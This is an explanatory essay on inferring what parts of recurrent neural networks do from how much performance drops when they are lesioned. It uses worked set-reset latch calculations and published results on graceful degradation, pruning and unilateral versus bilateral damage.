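# Inferring function from performance loss after lesioning recurrent networks

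## What is a lesion of a recurrent network, and how is lost performance measured?

A lesion study disables part of a system, measures how much worse the system then performs, and infers from the loss what the missing part did. Physiologists began using this method on brains in the early nineteenth century. Researchers now also use it on artificial neural networks, where they can remove a part exactly, put it back, and repeat the test as often as they like. Many of them call a lesion an ablation. The method is still an inference, and a difficult one for recurrent networks, even though it looks safer in a network than in a brain because the experimenter can inspect every connection.

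A recurrent network is one whose units feed back into one another, so that its present state depends on its past states. Each unit holds a single number, its activity, and recomputes it at every time step. Jarne and Laje (2019), in *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks as a function of network size*, used one of the simplest rules for this:

$$h_{t+1} = \sigma\left(W_{rec}\,h_t + W_{in}\,x_t\right)$$

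Here $h_t$ lists the activities of all units at time $t$, and $x_t$ is the input. The table $W_{rec}$ holds the recurrent connections. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$, called a weight, sets how strongly unit $j$ drives unit $i$. $W_{in}$ does the same for the inputs. The function $\sigma$ squashes each sum into a fixed range, in this case between −1 and 1. A readout, $z_t = W_{out}\,h_t$, computes the answer as a weighted sum of the activities. The readout has no state, so any information the network keeps about past inputs must be in $h_t$.

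Jarne and Laje's networks had 50 units and therefore 2,500 recurrent connections. One of their tasks was a delayed logical AND. Each of two inputs could carry a 20-millisecond pulse, and about 20 milliseconds later the output had to go high only if both inputs had carried one. By then the pulses were over, so only the activity circulating in the network could preserve information about them.

### Kinds of lesion

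The smallest lesion cuts one connection by setting its weight to zero. A larger lesion silences a whole unit. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) lesioned every part of a network of 19 units and 51 connections that played the arcade game Space Invaders. They silenced a unit by disabling its connections. Other experimenters leave the connections intact and hold the unit's activity at zero.

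Output units need more care, since a network with no working output cannot do anything. In *Who Does What?* (2000), Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin therefore decoupled these units, cutting the feedback from each unit to the rest of the network but leaving its output working. The lost performance then reflects what the unit contributed through feedback.

A lesion can also replace a signal. The experimenter may clamp a unit to a constant, such as 1 or the unit's average activity, or feed noise into it. In work on evolved networks and logic circuits, "knockout" usually means deleting a gate or unit, or fixing its value. The replacement value is what the lesioned part carries instead of its own signal. Zero is also a replacement value, and the choice of value can change the measured loss.

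Other lesions remove many connections at once. Jarne and Laje removed connections in order of strength, starting with the weakest. Senthil and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations*, compared several ways of choosing which connections to remove, including random choice, in networks that each had 512 units and 261,632 recurrent connections. Their aim was pruning, which means removing connections while preserving the network's function, but pruning a network without retraining it is also a form of lesioning.

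### Dose and severity

The damage dose is the fraction of units, connections or weights that a lesion removes. Cutting one of the 51 connections in the Space Invaders network is a dose of about 2 per cent. The dose describes what the experimenter did, and carries no information about what happened to performance. For that one needs a second number, the severity:

$$S = \frac{P_{intact} - P_{lesioned}}{P_{intact} - P_{chance}}$$

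$P$ is the score on the task. Severity is 0 if the lesion leaves $P$ unchanged and 1 if it reduces $P$ to chance.

Fakhar and Hilgetag's intact network averaged 337 points a game, and a program that picked its moves at random averaged 148. Suppose a lesion lowers the network's average to 200 (an invented figure). The severity is (337 − 200) / (337 − 148) = 137/189, or about 0.72. This means the network has lost about 72 per cent of its advantage over random play, although it still scores 59 per cent of its intact average.

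Many studies skip the correction for chance. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues divided the lesioned score by the intact one, as did Senthil and Chaudhuri, who also marked the chance level on their plots. The correction matters most when damage is heavy. In Senthil and Chaudhuri's networks, random removal quickly reduced accuracy to less than 11 per cent of its intact value. That is close to chance, so the severity is close to 1, although the uncorrected ratio makes it look as if a tenth of the ability survived.

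The right baseline for chance is not obvious, and severities from two studies are comparable only if their baselines are comparable. Fakhar and Hilgetag also ran their network with random noise in place of the game's images, and it scored 175. With the game restored but the connection weights shuffled, it scored 129. Using these baselines in the example gives a severity of 0.85 or 0.66 for the same lesion and the same lesioned score of 200. In the AND task, if all four combinations of inputs are equally common, an output stuck at low is right three times out of four, which a coin-flip baseline would count as half the ability intact.

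Severity can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Silencing either of two units in the Space Invaders network improved the score, so the severity was negative. A value above 1 means the damaged network does worse than chance.

The scores are noisy. Fakhar and Hilgetag picked their network because it had scored 1,300 points during its evolution, but it then averaged 337. A handful of games would have given very little information about a lesion's effect, so they ran 512 trials of 16 games, or more than 8,000 games, for each single lesion.

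### Does the dose determine the severity?

Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, gave the best-known affirmative answer in 1929. He trained rats on a maze until they could run it ten times in a row without error. He then removed part of the cortex, waited ten days, and counted the errors they made in relearning the maze. He reported that the deficit depended on how much cortex he removed and not on where he removed it, a principle known as mass action. He also proposed the principle of equipotentiality, which holds that one area can take over the function of another that has been destroyed. *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate*, a textbook passage from W. W. Norton, explains that the two principles are compatible because a larger injury leaves less intact tissue to take over.

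Lashley was arguing against a tradition that assigned each function to its own place in the brain. In an earlier round of the dispute, the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall believed that separate faculties had separate organs, while the physiologist Pierre Flourens cut away brains in successive slices and concluded that they worked as a unit. According to the website Serendip Studio, Gall complained that slicing damages all the organs at once, so it cannot show whether they are separate. This is a good objection, and it also applies to removing random units or weights from a network. Scattered damage will, on average, reduce performance more as more units or weights are removed, even if every function has its own location.

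Lashley's position was also less absolute than the slogan. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, Lashley and Wiley acknowledged that some functions have an all-or-nothing dependence on a particular area, while others decline more as the injury gets larger. In the maze, Lashley reported no significant loss in any rat with less than 10 per cent of its cortex destroyed, and rarely a serious loss below 15 per cent.

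Thomas (1970), in *Mass Function and Equipotentiality*, regrouped the animals in those data by lesion location. Five rats missing 9.7 to 11.0 per cent of the cortex made significantly more errors after surgery, and all five had damage in the parieto-occipital region, towards the back of the brain. Among rats with slightly larger lesions, the five with clear damage to that region got worse. Four with little or no damage there showed no significant change, although four animals are too few to establish much. But five rats with lesions of under 5 per cent in the same region showed no deficit, so lesion size must have mattered too. Thomas's conclusion that both location and size mattered seems about right.

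Artificial networks allow a much cleaner test, because an experimenter can hold the dose fixed and change only which connections are removed. Senthil and Chaudhuri did this in 24 networks trained on eight tasks that require working memory, timing and similar abilities. Averaged over doses from 10 to 80 per cent, random removal left about 9 per cent of intact accuracy, while removing the weakest connections left about 69 per cent. A third method, which also took into account how the activities of the two connected units varied together under injected noise, left about 75 per cent. None of these three methods adjusted the surviving weights, and the networks were not retrained.

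Part of the gap arises because the dose is counted in connections. The weakest half of the connections carries less than half of the total strength, so the random lesion removed more strength. Even so, this result contradicts mass action in its plain form. The same dose can also have different effects in different networks. Jarne and Laje's 50-unit networks stopped working correctly on the AND task once the weakest 20 per cent of connections were removed, whereas Senthil and Chaudhuri's larger networks were still well above chance on their own tasks with the weakest 60 per cent removed.

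Aharonov-Barki and colleagues use a localisation index to place networks between the two positions in Lashley's dispute. The index is 0 if every unit contributes equally to a task, which they identify with full equipotentiality, and 1 if only one unit contributes. Three networks that they had evolved to control simulated foraging agents scored 0.56, 0.35 and 0.47, so neither position describes them well.

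### Why feedback makes the inference harder

In a network without feedback, the effects of a lesion travel only forward. Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018), in *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, silenced random units in a three-layer network that chose between gambles. A lesion in the second layer of such a network leaves the first layer unchanged, and its effect passes through the third layer once.

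If the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$ in a recurrent network is cut while $j$ is active, then one step later only unit $i$ has the wrong activity. After the next step, every unit that receives input from $i$ is wrong as well. In Jarne and Laje's fully connected networks, that means all 50 units are wrong two milliseconds into a 200-millisecond trial.

The update rule shows what happens from there on. Write $\Delta$ for the weights that the lesion removes, and $\delta_t$ for the difference between the damaged and the intact activities at time $t$. As long as the difference is small,

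$$\delta_{t+1} \approx D_t\left[(W_{rec} - \Delta)\,\delta_t - \Delta\,h_t\right]$$

where $D_t$ holds the slope of $\sigma$ at each unit. The term $\Delta h_t$ is the signal that the missing weights would have carried, and the network goes without it afresh at every step. The other term is the accumulated difference from earlier steps, which the surviving connections send round again. Depending on those connections it may die away or grow, so a tiny lesion can have a large effect for reasons that lie mostly outside the lesioned part.

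Fakhar and Hilgetag measured this spread by comparing the correlations between all pairs of units before and after each single lesion and adding up the changes. Lesions that disturbed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more. The final score therefore measures how the whole remaining network behaves once its activity has changed, not the intact performance minus the lesioned part's share. Senthil and Chaudhuri add that the importance of a connection in a recurrent network can change over time, which a single score for a whole trial averages out.

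### What people infer from a loss

The most modest inference is that the more performance drops, the more the network depended on the lesioned part. Redundancy is a familiar problem for this inference, because if two units can compensate for each other, removing either one lowers performance only a little.

In the Space Invaders network, how important unit 0 seems depends on whether the lesion cuts one connection or silences the whole unit. Unit 0 is the output unit for "no action", and an inhibitory connection to itself limits its activity. Cutting that connection reduced performance more than cutting any other, because the unit became overactive and the agent too often did nothing. Silencing the whole unit barely reduced performance.

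Inferring how a network fails from how much performance it lost is a bolder step, because different failures can produce the same score. A damaged network's failure profile is the pattern of its errors across inputs or tasks. In the AND task, for example, one lesion leaves the output stuck at low, so the network fails only when both inputs carry a pulse. Another makes the output follow the second input and ignore the first, so the network fails only when the second pulse comes alone. Both networks get three of the four input combinations right, so no formula applied to that score can distinguish them. Neuropsychologists have long looked for double dissociations, in which one lesion impairs one task more than another and a second lesion does the reverse, partly because a single total hides such differences.

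The boldest inference is from lost performance to function, meaning what the lesioned part computes. Fakhar and Hilgetag cite a well-known warning from Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games would still start. Some lesions stopped particular games. Jonas and Kording called it "grossly misleading" to conclude that those transistors were specific to those games, because each transistor carries out a simple operation that any game might use. They could say so only because they already knew how the chip worked. For the same reason, a fair test of this last inference in a recurrent network has to start from a circuit whose parts have functions already known by other means.

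## What does lost performance reveal in a memory circuit whose every gate is known?

A set-reset latch is about the smallest recurrent circuit that does anything useful. It stores one bit, Q, and has two input lines. A 1 on the set line S makes the bit 1, a 1 on the reset line R makes it 0, and while both lines are 0 the bit stays as it was. The rule for its next value is

$$Q_{next} = S \;\text{ OR }\; (Q \;\text{ AND NOT }\; R)$$

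*The SR Latch*, a page of engineering course notes from the Australian National University, gives the same equation for a standard latch design and states the usual convention that S and R are never both 1.

The circuit needs three logic gates and one feedback wire. An inverter computes NOT R, so its output is 1 except during a reset. An AND gate lets the old bit through only while the inverter's output is 1. An OR gate combines the result with S to produce the new Q. The feedback wire, called the memory line here, carries Q back to the AND gate for the next step, so everything the circuit retains about the past passes along it.

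Researchers train recurrent networks on the same task. Jarne and Laje used exactly this rule, with separate set and reset inputs that never pulsed together. Of 20 networks, 95 per cent learned it from one kind of random starting weights and 65 per cent from another. Their damage tests, however, covered only the AND task. Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, trained networks to hold two bits, each with its own ON and OFF line. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, used three bits, each with a single line that carried positive or negative pulses. The function of every part of the latch is known beforehand, unlike that of the units in these networks.

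### The eight lesions

Suppose each step's input is a hold (both lines 0) with probability h, and otherwise a set or a reset with equal probability. The circuit must output the correct bit after every step. The intact latch always does, and a constant answer is right half the time because the bit is 1 on half the steps in the long run. The losses below are calculated from the rule, not taken from a published experiment.

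When h = 1/3, the stored bit (0 or 1) and the input (hold, set or reset) form six equally likely combinations. If the AND gate reads the memory line as 0, the rule reduces to Q(next) = S. The circuit then fails only when it should hold a 1, which is one combination in six, so the loss is 1/6. Dividing this by 1/2, the intact latch's margin over a constant answer, gives a severity of 1/3.

The other single lesions work out in the same way. "Stuck at 0" means that a gate's output is 0 whatever its inputs are.

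| Lesion | What is left of the rule | Long-run loss | Severity | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory line read as 0 | S | 1/6 | 1/3 | forgets ones |
| Memory line read as 1 | S OR NOT R | 1/6 | 1/3 | forgets zeros |
| Inverter stuck at 0 | S | 1/6 | 1/3 | forgets ones |
| AND gate stuck at 0 | S | 1/6 | 1/3 | forgets ones |
| Inverter stuck at 1 | S OR Q | 1/2 | 1 | cannot reset |
| AND gate stuck at 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | always outputs 1 |
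| OR gate stuck at 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | always outputs 0 |
| OR gate stuck at 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | always outputs 1 |

The memory is gone in the four rows with a severity of 1/3, although a severity that low could be mistaken for partial impairment. Q has dropped out of the rule in these rows, so the output depends only on the current input. The circuit still scores 5/6 because two thirds of the steps are sets and resets, which need no memory, and a fixed guess gets half of the holds right.

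A different baseline would make this visible. No circuit without memory can score more than 5/6 on this test. Measured from 5/6 instead of 1/2, the four memory-destroying lesions each have a severity of 1, and the other four each have a severity of 3. Both baselines are valid, but 1/2, the score of a constant answer, is the one for measuring how well the circuit does the task, while 5/6 is the one for measuring how much its memory adds.

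### Same loss, different failure, and the reverse

The two lesions of the memory line cause the same performance loss but opposite errors. For a set followed by two holds, the correct outputs are 1, 1, 1. The circuit whose line is read as 0 outputs 1, 0, 0, while the circuit whose line is read as 1 gets all three right. For a reset followed by two holds, the correct outputs are 0, 0, 0. The circuit whose line is read as 1 now outputs 0, 1, 1, and the other makes no errors. Over a long test, both circuits make errors equally often, so the loss of 1/6 doesn't show which bit a circuit forgets. That difference would matter if forgetting a 1 meant a missed alarm and forgetting a 0 meant a false alarm.

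Conversely, lesions of three different parts can leave the same circuit behind. An AND gate outputs 0 whenever either of its inputs is 0, so the result is the same whether the memory line, the inverter's output or the gate's own output is stuck at 0. Lecture notes on circuit testing from Washington State University list this as a simplification, in which a constant 0 replaces an AND gate with an input stuck at 0. Circuit engineers call such faults functionally equivalent. In the definition used by Veneris, Chang and colleagues, this means that no input can distinguish the faults at the circuit's outputs. Their definition concerns circuits without feedback, but it carries over because these three lesions leave the same rule for every combination of S, R and Q. If the damaged latches start from the same bit and receive the same inputs, they will always give the same outputs.

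The inverter stores nothing. Its output depends only on the current value of R and signals whether a reset is under way. But an experimenter who did not know the wiring, and who found that the latch forgets ones but still sets and resets correctly when the inverter is fixed at 0, would naturally infer that the inverter stores ones. That inference from loss to function is wrong. Fixing the inverter at 0 gives the AND gate the same input at every step that it would receive during a reset, so the stored bit is lost elsewhere in the circuit.

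### One gate, two losses

The inverter's measured importance also depends on the replacement value. The performance loss is 1/6 when its output is stuck at 0 and 1/2 when it is stuck at 1. With the inverter stuck at 1, the AND gate never blocks the old bit, so the first set makes the circuit's output 1 and no reset can return it to 0. The Australian National University notes introduce this circuit, an OR gate with its output fed back to its input, as a "set latch", which can be set but not reset.

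Replacing each part's signal with 0 would rank the OR gate first, with a loss of 1/2, and the other three parts equal at 1/6. Replacing each signal with 1 would give all three gates a loss of 1/2 and the memory line a smaller loss. Neither ranking deserves much trust, and the second places the memory line last even though it is the only part that carries information from the past.

Replacing the inverter's output with a fair coin toss at every step gives yet another loss, 1/5. Half the errors are 1s that should be 0s and half are 0s that should be 1s, a mixture that neither fixed value produces. The inverter's importance therefore has no single value, even in a circuit this small, because the loss depends on what replaces its output.

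A gate's loss depends on where the gate sits as well. The same course notes describe a second latch design, with the rule

$$Q_{next} = (S \;\text{ OR }\; Q) \;\text{ AND NOT }\; R$$

The two rules give identical outputs as long as S and R are never 1 together. The second rule can be built from an inverter, an OR gate and an AND gate, with the AND gate now last. Fixing the inverter or the AND gate at 0 makes the output permanently 0, and the performance loss is 1/2, up from 1/6 in the first design. Fixing the OR gate at 1 now produces a loss of 1/6, down from 1/2. Gates of the same name therefore have different lesion scores in the two latches, even though the intact latches behave identically on permitted inputs. A high loss for the AND gate depends on how the circuit is wired, and another circuit that solves the same task may not show it.

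### The loss depends on the test

The value h = 1/3 used so far was arbitrary. Reading the memory line as 0 causes errors on half of the hold steps and no others, so the loss is h/2 for any h. With the same circuit and lesion, the loss is 5 percentage points (severity 0.1) if holds make up a tenth of the test and 45 points (severity 0.9) if they make up nine tenths. The OR gate's loss stays at 50 points throughout, so the OR gate looks ten times as important as the memory line on the first test and barely more important on the second.

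Correcting for chance does not help, because a constant answer scores 1/2 at every h. The severity equals h, so it measures how often the experimenter asked a question that needed memory.

Published tests differ a good deal in how often each bit receives input. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a three-bit task with a pulse probability of 0.1 per time step. Tomoda and colleagues used a probability of 0.002 per step on each line, with pulses 40 steps long, so each bit received no input on roughly 85 per cent of steps. They counted a network as successful if its outputs were correct on more than 90 per cent of steps. All 20 networks trained with their method passed, as did 20 trained without it. The criterion is sensible with that many holds, since a circuit with no memory would be wrong about 40 per cent of the time.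 On a latch test with h = 0.1, a memoryless circuit would score 95 per cent and pass.

Another way to set the weight on memory is to choose which steps to score. In the flip-flop task used for language models, the input is a string of instructions to write a value, ignore a value or read back the last one written. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) included this task among 16 small tests of 24 network designs and scored only the answers to read instructions. Scoring the latch only on its hold steps has a similar effect. If the memory line is then read as 0, the latch gets half the scored steps wrong at every h, the same as answering at random.

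Even with this scoring, the mix of instructions can matter in a trained network, because the network must hold each value for longer when writes are rarer. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) reports one test on strings in which 80 per cent of the instructions were "ignore" and another in which 98 per cent were. A latch made of ideal gates holds a bit indefinitely, so the longer wait doesn't affect its accuracy, but a network whose activity drifts could pass the first test and fail the second.

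The loss also depends on the length of each trial. The table gives long-run losses, but the inverter stuck at 1 does no harm until a reset follows a set. If every trial starts with the bit at 0 and lasts two steps, again with h = 1/3, the stuck inverter produces an error only on a set followed by a reset, and the memory line read as 0 produces one only on a set followed by a hold. Each is one of nine equally likely sequences, so the two lesions have the same loss. In five-step trials, the loss is about 20 points for the inverter and 12 for the memory line. The full gap, 50 points against 17, appears only in long runs.

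### Scoring each kind of step separately

Much of this confusion disappears if the experimenter scores holds, sets and resets separately. Write $e$ for the error rate on each kind of step. The overall loss in the long run is

$$L = h\,e_{hold} + \frac{1-h}{2}\left(e_{set} + e_{reset}\right)$$

The three error rates do not depend on h for any of the eight lesions, so researchers can use them to compare tests with different mixes and to calculate the loss for an untested mix. The separate rates also distinguish between lesions that have the same loss of 1/2. With the OR gate stuck at 0, the circuit fails every set and no reset, and the reverse happens when the gate is stuck at 1.

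The hold score on its own is useless here. It is exactly one half after all eight lesions, whether the circuit has lost only its memory or has stopped responding altogether. To distinguish a circuit that forgets ones from one that forgets zeros, the experimenter has to divide the holds once more, by the bit that was stored:

| Lesions | Holding a 1 | Holding a 0 | Set | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
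| Memory line, inverter or AND gate at 0 | wrong | right | right | right |
| Memory line at 1 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Inverter, AND gate or OR gate at 1 | right | wrong | right | wrong |
| OR gate at 0 | wrong | right | wrong | right |

Finer scoring divides the eight lesions into four failure profiles, whereas the overall loss took only two values. No way of grouping the steps can distinguish the three lesions in the first row, including those to the inverter and the memory line, because all three leave the circuit with the same rule, and therefore the same output on every step.

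### Separating the inverter from the memory line

To distinguish the two parts, the experimenter has to intervene differently, most simply by repeating each lesion with the opposite replacement value. The latch still resets with the memory line held at 1 but not with the inverter held at 1, so the two parts cannot be doing the same job.

The inverter and the AND gate are harder to tell apart because they share a row of the table at both values. Their effects differ only before the first set. If the latch starts with the bit at 0 and receives only holds, it correctly keeps outputting 0 with the inverter stuck at 1, but outputs 1 immediately with the AND gate stuck at 1. Those few steps are easy to miss among the thousands in a long random test, so the experimenter needs to control the starting state as well as the lesion.

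Restoring a signal to a damaged latch is more informative than removing another one. Lesioning two parts at once can show how they depend on each other, but a successful repair identifies the missing signal. Suppose we run an intact latch beside the damaged one on the same inputs and, at every step, copy the intact latch's stored bit into the memory input of the damaged latch's AND gate. If the lesion was in the memory line, every error disappears. If the inverter is stuck at 0, nothing changes, because the AND gate still outputs 0. Copying the intact inverter's output into the AND gate's other input instead repairs the inverter lesion but not the memory-line lesion. If the AND gate itself is stuck, neither copy helps.

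Lost performance still does not show how the lesioned part produced its signal. To find out, the experimenter can leave the latch intact and record the inverter's output, first while switching R with the stored bit held fixed, then while switching the bit with R held fixed. The output flips every time R switches but never when the bit does. These two short recordings establish that the inverter computes NOT R, which none of the eight losses could do.

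## Does the share of performance lost predict how a damaged network behaves?

We could calculate the latch's losses because we knew its rule. In a trained network of 50 or 2,000 units, experimenters have to measure the losses, and they have time to test only a few of the possible lesions. A measured loss is therefore most useful if it predicts an effect they haven't measured, such as that of a larger lesion, or of the same lesion in another network or on another task.

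### How the loss grows with the dose

Jarne and Laje found their 20 per cent limit for the AND task by removing progressively more connections from ten trained networks, weakest first. At each step they measured the distance between the actual and correct outputs for each of the four input combinations. With 14 per cent removed (350 connections), the distance was above 1 for every combination, which they describe as deteriorated output. At 20 per cent it was above 1.5, which they count as failure. Removing only positive or only negative connections also disrupted the task, with no apparent difference between the two.

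These distances have no chance level as a baseline, so they are not severities. An output with the right shape but the wrong height also increases the distance, even if a reader of the output could still tell high from low.

The abstract of Jarne and Laje's journal version, *Exploring weight initialization, diversity of solutions, and degradation in recurrent neural networks* (2023), describes performance as degrading gracefully. That seems generous for networks that went from deteriorated to unusable between 14 and 20 per cent. The curves are also averages over ten networks, so they could look graceful even if no single network degraded gracefully.

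A simple calculation shows how. Suppose that every unit excites every other unit equally, and that the weights coming into each unit add up to $w$. If all units have the same activity $h$, the update rule becomes $h_{t+1} = \tanh(w\,h_t)$, where tanh is the squashing function that Jarne and Laje used. Removing a random fraction $p$ of the connections leaves each unit with about $(1-p)w$ of incoming weight, so the network can hold an activity $h$ only if

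$$h = \tanh\left((1-p)\,w\,h\right)$$

This equation has a nonzero solution only when $(1-p)w$ is greater than 1. With $w = 1.5$, the stored activity is 0.86 in the intact network, 0.66 after a dose of 20 per cent, 0.37 after 30 per cent, and zero at doses of a third or more. If the readout counts anything above 0.3 as a stored 1, accuracy does not change until the dose reaches about 31 per cent, when the network loses every stored 1 at once. An experimenter who stopped at 30 per cent would measure a severity of 0 and have no warning of the collapse.

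The collapse comes at about 17 per cent if $w$ is 1.25 and at about 48 per cent if $w$ is 2. Averaging many such networks produces a gentle slope that none of them follows. Trained networks are messier, and some may well degrade gradually, but an average curve is not enough to show that they do. Balasubramani and colleagues silenced between 5 and 75 per cent of the units in a layer of a feedforward network and averaged over 300 networks, so the same caution applies to their results. Larger lesions reduced performance more in every layer, and the deficits were greater when the two gambles were close in value. The average loss at a given lesion size therefore also depends on how many hard choices the test contains.

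Jarne and Laje also tested removing a single percentile of connections at a time, which is only 25 connections, instead of all connections up to a given strength. The output deteriorated at percentiles "a little higher than before". Taken at face value, removing 25 slightly stronger connections did about as much harm as removing some 350 weaker ones. This is surprising because the 25 were still among the weaker connections in the network, and the result deserves replication. If it holds up, it supports Senthil and Chaudhuri's finding that the loss depends heavily on which connections are removed.

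### Same behaviour, different dynamics

Jarne and Laje also found that networks with the same behaviour on the AND task had different internal activity. In one network, each of the four input combinations led to its own fixed point, a state the network stays in once it gets there. In another, the combinations with no pulse or two pulses led to fixed points, but a pulse on just one input led to a limit cycle, a loop of states that repeats indefinitely. The output still stayed low, so the units' oscillations must have cancelled in the weighted sum that forms the readout.

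They found the same variety in networks of 500 units and in most of their other tasks. One network that had learned the set-reset task held a 1 as a fixed point and a 0 as a limit cycle. After a reset, its output returned to the starting value but its internal state did not.

Jarne and Laje did not test whether networks with fixed points and networks with limit cycles fail differently. Their damage curves pool the ten networks without separating them by dynamics, so the paper gives no evidence that the two types differ in how much damage they survive or in the errors they produce. They might differ, because damage could shift a fixed point slightly and leave the output nearly right, whereas oscillations that no longer cancel would make the output waver. Sorting the networks by type before plotting the curves would be a simple first test.

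### Concentrated and scattered damage

The dose also leaves out how the damage is distributed. Neurologists have known since the 1950s that removing the hippocampus on both sides can destroy the ability to form memories, while removing it on one side usually has a mild effect. In *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*, Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues (2013) found the same difference in a recurrent network even when they held the total amount of damage constant, so the extra tissue removed in two-sided operations may not fully explain it.

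Their network had two pools of hidden units, left and right, with dense connections within each pool and sparse ones between them. It learned 48 objects, each with a name, a description and a set of visual features. The experimenters removed connections at random, either with some probability on both sides or with twice that probability on one side only. They tested ten networks on naming pictures and on matching words to pictures. For the same total amount of damage, damaging both sides impaired performance on both tasks much more than damaging one. Even the complete loss of one side had a relatively small effect.

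To explain this, they compared the activity that an object's name produces in the hidden units with the activity that its picture produces. In an intact network the two patterns are similar, which is how the network can match a word to its picture. Schapiro and colleagues worked out the effect of damage in a simpler feedforward version. If a fraction $R$ of the weights into one side survives, the similarity between the two patterns on that side falls to about $R$ times its original value. The signal from that side also becomes weaker, so it counts for less in the whole. If the similarity starts at 1 and the two sides are equally strong, their equations reduce to

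$$C = \frac{R_l^2 + R_r^2}{R_l + R_r}$$

where $C$ is the similarity across both sides, and $R_l$ and $R_r$ are the surviving fractions on the left and right.

Removing half of all the weights evenly gives a similarity of $C = 0.5$. Removing the same number from the right side alone gives $C = 1$, because no weights remain there to distort the pattern. One-sided damage lowers the similarity most, to $C = 0.83$, when about 59 per cent of that side's weights are gone, and removing more raises it again. A partly destroyed side does more harm than a missing one because it sends an incorrect signal instead of none.

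In the recurrent network, similarity fell faster as the dose increased because feedback compounds the errors. Here too, one-sided damage was much less harmful, because few connections lead to the other side and most of the distortion stays on the damaged side.

Schapiro and colleagues tested whether redundancy between the two sides could explain the advantage of one-sided damage. They ran undamaged networks and then left some units out of the analysis, either all from one side or evenly from both. The choice made no reliable difference, so the two sides were no more redundant with each other than each was within itself. The advantage appeared only when the damage could distort the activity of the remaining units.

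Concentrated damage is worse than scattered damage when it destroys the only side a function depends on. In Schapiro and colleagues' networks, the left side had slightly more connections to the verbal units, and damage to it impaired naming more than the same damage to the right side did. On word-to-picture matching, which side was damaged made very little difference. A single lesion can therefore impair two tasks to different degrees, even when both use the same hidden units.

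### Damage to one component on four tasks

Thornton, Shey and Su (2026), in *Extreme Length Generalization in a Compact Recurrent Architecture for One-Shot Exploration*, compared damage across tasks more systematically. They lesioned FRANK, a 507,000-parameter network with three main kinds of component. Four recurrent modules hold information for different lengths of time, a memory returns stored items that match a query, and a "reflex" pathway without feedback responds to the current input. Thornton and Shey work for FRANK Autonomous Systems, which builds the network, so an independent replication would be useful, though the paper does include several results unfavorable to FRANK.

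The researchers trained the architecture separately on four tasks. In "chain", the network adds up digits and gives the last digit of the total at every step. In "copy", it reproduces a sequence. In "recall", it retrieves an item after irrelevant ones, and in "sum", it keeps a running total. Before any damage, accuracy was at least 97.5 per cent in every case. The researchers then set a random fraction of one component's weights to zero and left the other components intact.

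After the reflex pathway lost 70 per cent of its weights, accuracy was still 97.1 per cent on the copy task but only 10.3 per cent on the sum task. Recall depended on the recurrent modules alone, while on the chain task the components differed in how much they mattered. Each task had its own trained networks, so the pathway had the same design but different weights across tasks. This makes the comparison weaker than the one between naming and matching in a single network. Still, the loss on the copy task would not have predicted the loss on the sum task.

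The comparison also depended on the dose. Damage to the reflex pathway seriously reduced performance on the sum task only at higher doses, so a test at 10 per cent would have missed most of the pathway's importance.

Thornton and colleagues argue that the components developed different functions during training because their structures differ. They acknowledge that they have not run the control needed to support this, training and lesioning a version with three structurally identical components. If that version also had four distinct damage profiles, the explanation would be wrong. Identical components could develop different functions just because their random starting weights differ.

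They also damaged whole networks by removing weights at random from all components. At a dose of 10 per cent, a gated recurrent unit network (GRU), a standard recurrent design with learned multiplicative gates, still had 99.6 per cent accuracy. FRANK had 65.6 per cent, which was the second-best result among the eight designs. Ranking the networks by robustness to damage would be a poor guide to other kinds of robustness. On chain sequences 100,000 times longer than those in training, six of ten undamaged FRANK networks made no errors, while the GRUs scored between 10 and 30 per cent.

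Even with the design, task and dose fixed, the loss depended on which weights were removed. Thornton and colleagues tried ten random damage patterns at a dose of 20 per cent on the chain task. The standard deviation of FRANK's accuracy was about 7 percentage points, roughly twice that of the next most variable design. Part of this difference may reflect average accuracy, since a network near 100 per cent or near chance has little room to vary. But with a standard deviation of 7 points, two random lesions of the same size could easily produce accuracies 10 points apart, and an experimenter who tried only one could mistake a lucky draw for robustness.

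### From one network to the next

Two networks with the same design and training data usually start from different random weights. A seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so a study with a single seed is a study of one network. Thornton's earlier lesion analysis of FRANK was such a study, and the 2026 paper repeated it with ten networks per task, or eight for recall. The findings for copy and recall came out almost the same, but three claims about the other two tasks did not survive:

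- The memory had seemed essential on chain, but turned out to play only a supporting part.
- The reflex pathway had seemed critical on sum at low doses, but mattered only at higher ones.
- The components had seemed to fail together on sum, but this showed only over the full range of doses.

Thornton and colleagues withdrew a fourth claim, that designs which handle long sequences better are more fragile under damage. They had based it on FRANK being the most fragile design, but in the larger study FRANK was the second most robust.

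Keskin (2026), in *Von Economo neurons enable reliable social skill acquisition*, gives a more extreme example of variation between networks. Each network had 2,000 recurrent units that communicated by brief pulses, or spikes, and 40 faster units that carried the input straight to the output. The faster units are loosely modelled on Von Economo neurons, a type of large brain cell. The task was to sort patterns of spikes into two classes, and despite the title, Keskin does not claim to model social behaviour.

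Keskin trained 20 of these networks and then removed the fast units by setting their weights to zero. In 16 networks, accuracy changed by no more than 0.002. Three lost between 0.007 and 0.021. In the remaining network, accuracy fell from 0.989 to 0.620, a loss of 0.369. Chance is 0.5 with two classes, so the severity was about 0.75.

The average loss was 0.021, and nearly nine tenths of it came from the one network that collapsed. A researcher who lesioned only one of the 20 networks would have had an 80 per cent chance of finding no effect, and one who lesioned ten at random would have missed the collapse half the time. One collapse in 20 networks also does not establish how common such collapses are, since it is compatible with a rate of 1 in 200 or 1 in 5.

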